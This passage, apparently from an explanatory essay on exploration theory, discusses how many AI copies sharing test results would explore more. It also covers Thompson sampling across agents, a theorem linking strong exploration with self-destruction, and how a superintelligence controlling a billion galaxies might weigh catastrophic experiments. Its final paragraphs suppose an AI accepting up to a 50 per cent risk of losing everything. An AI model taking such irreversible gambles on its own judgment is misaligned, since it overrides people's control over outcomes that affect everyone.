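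An AI that runs as many copies also gains more from each test, because every copy can use the result. In the earlier medical example, the doctor abandoned a new treatment because one more trial would lose 0.3 expected cures, while even learning the true cure rate would add only 0.12 later. If a thousand doctors shared that knowledge, it would add about 119. Copies that pool what they learn should therefore run many tests that a single agent would reject, but each test would be a much smaller share of their combined work.

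The copies wouldn't need to be curious to explore well as a group. The second reader of the forum post describes a population in which each agent commits completely to one randomly drawn theory of the world and acts on it until the agent succeeds or is destroyed. This is Thompson sampling spread across many agents.

### Traps

Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that the agents with the strongest guarantees of continued exploration are also the most likely to destroy themselves. A superintelligence that survived long enough to mature would therefore be less likely to be one of these agents, though the theorem puts no limit on how long such an agent could last.

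A large superintelligence could make many tests safer by containing them. If it controlled a billion galaxies, an experiment that might ruin one of them would risk only a billionth of its resources, so the possible loss would be bounded, as in an ordinary bandit. Some experiments can't be contained, such as one that triggered vacuum decay. Physicists have considered this hypothetical change in the state of empty space, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

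The risk a Bayes-optimal agent would accept in an experiment of that kind depends on how much it still has to gain. If success would double the value of its future, it would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of losing everything, as with the red and green buttons. If success would improve its future by one part in a billion, it would accept a risk of only about one in a billion. As its technology approached its limits, it would refuse more and more experiments it would once have run, including some whose results it could not learn any other way.
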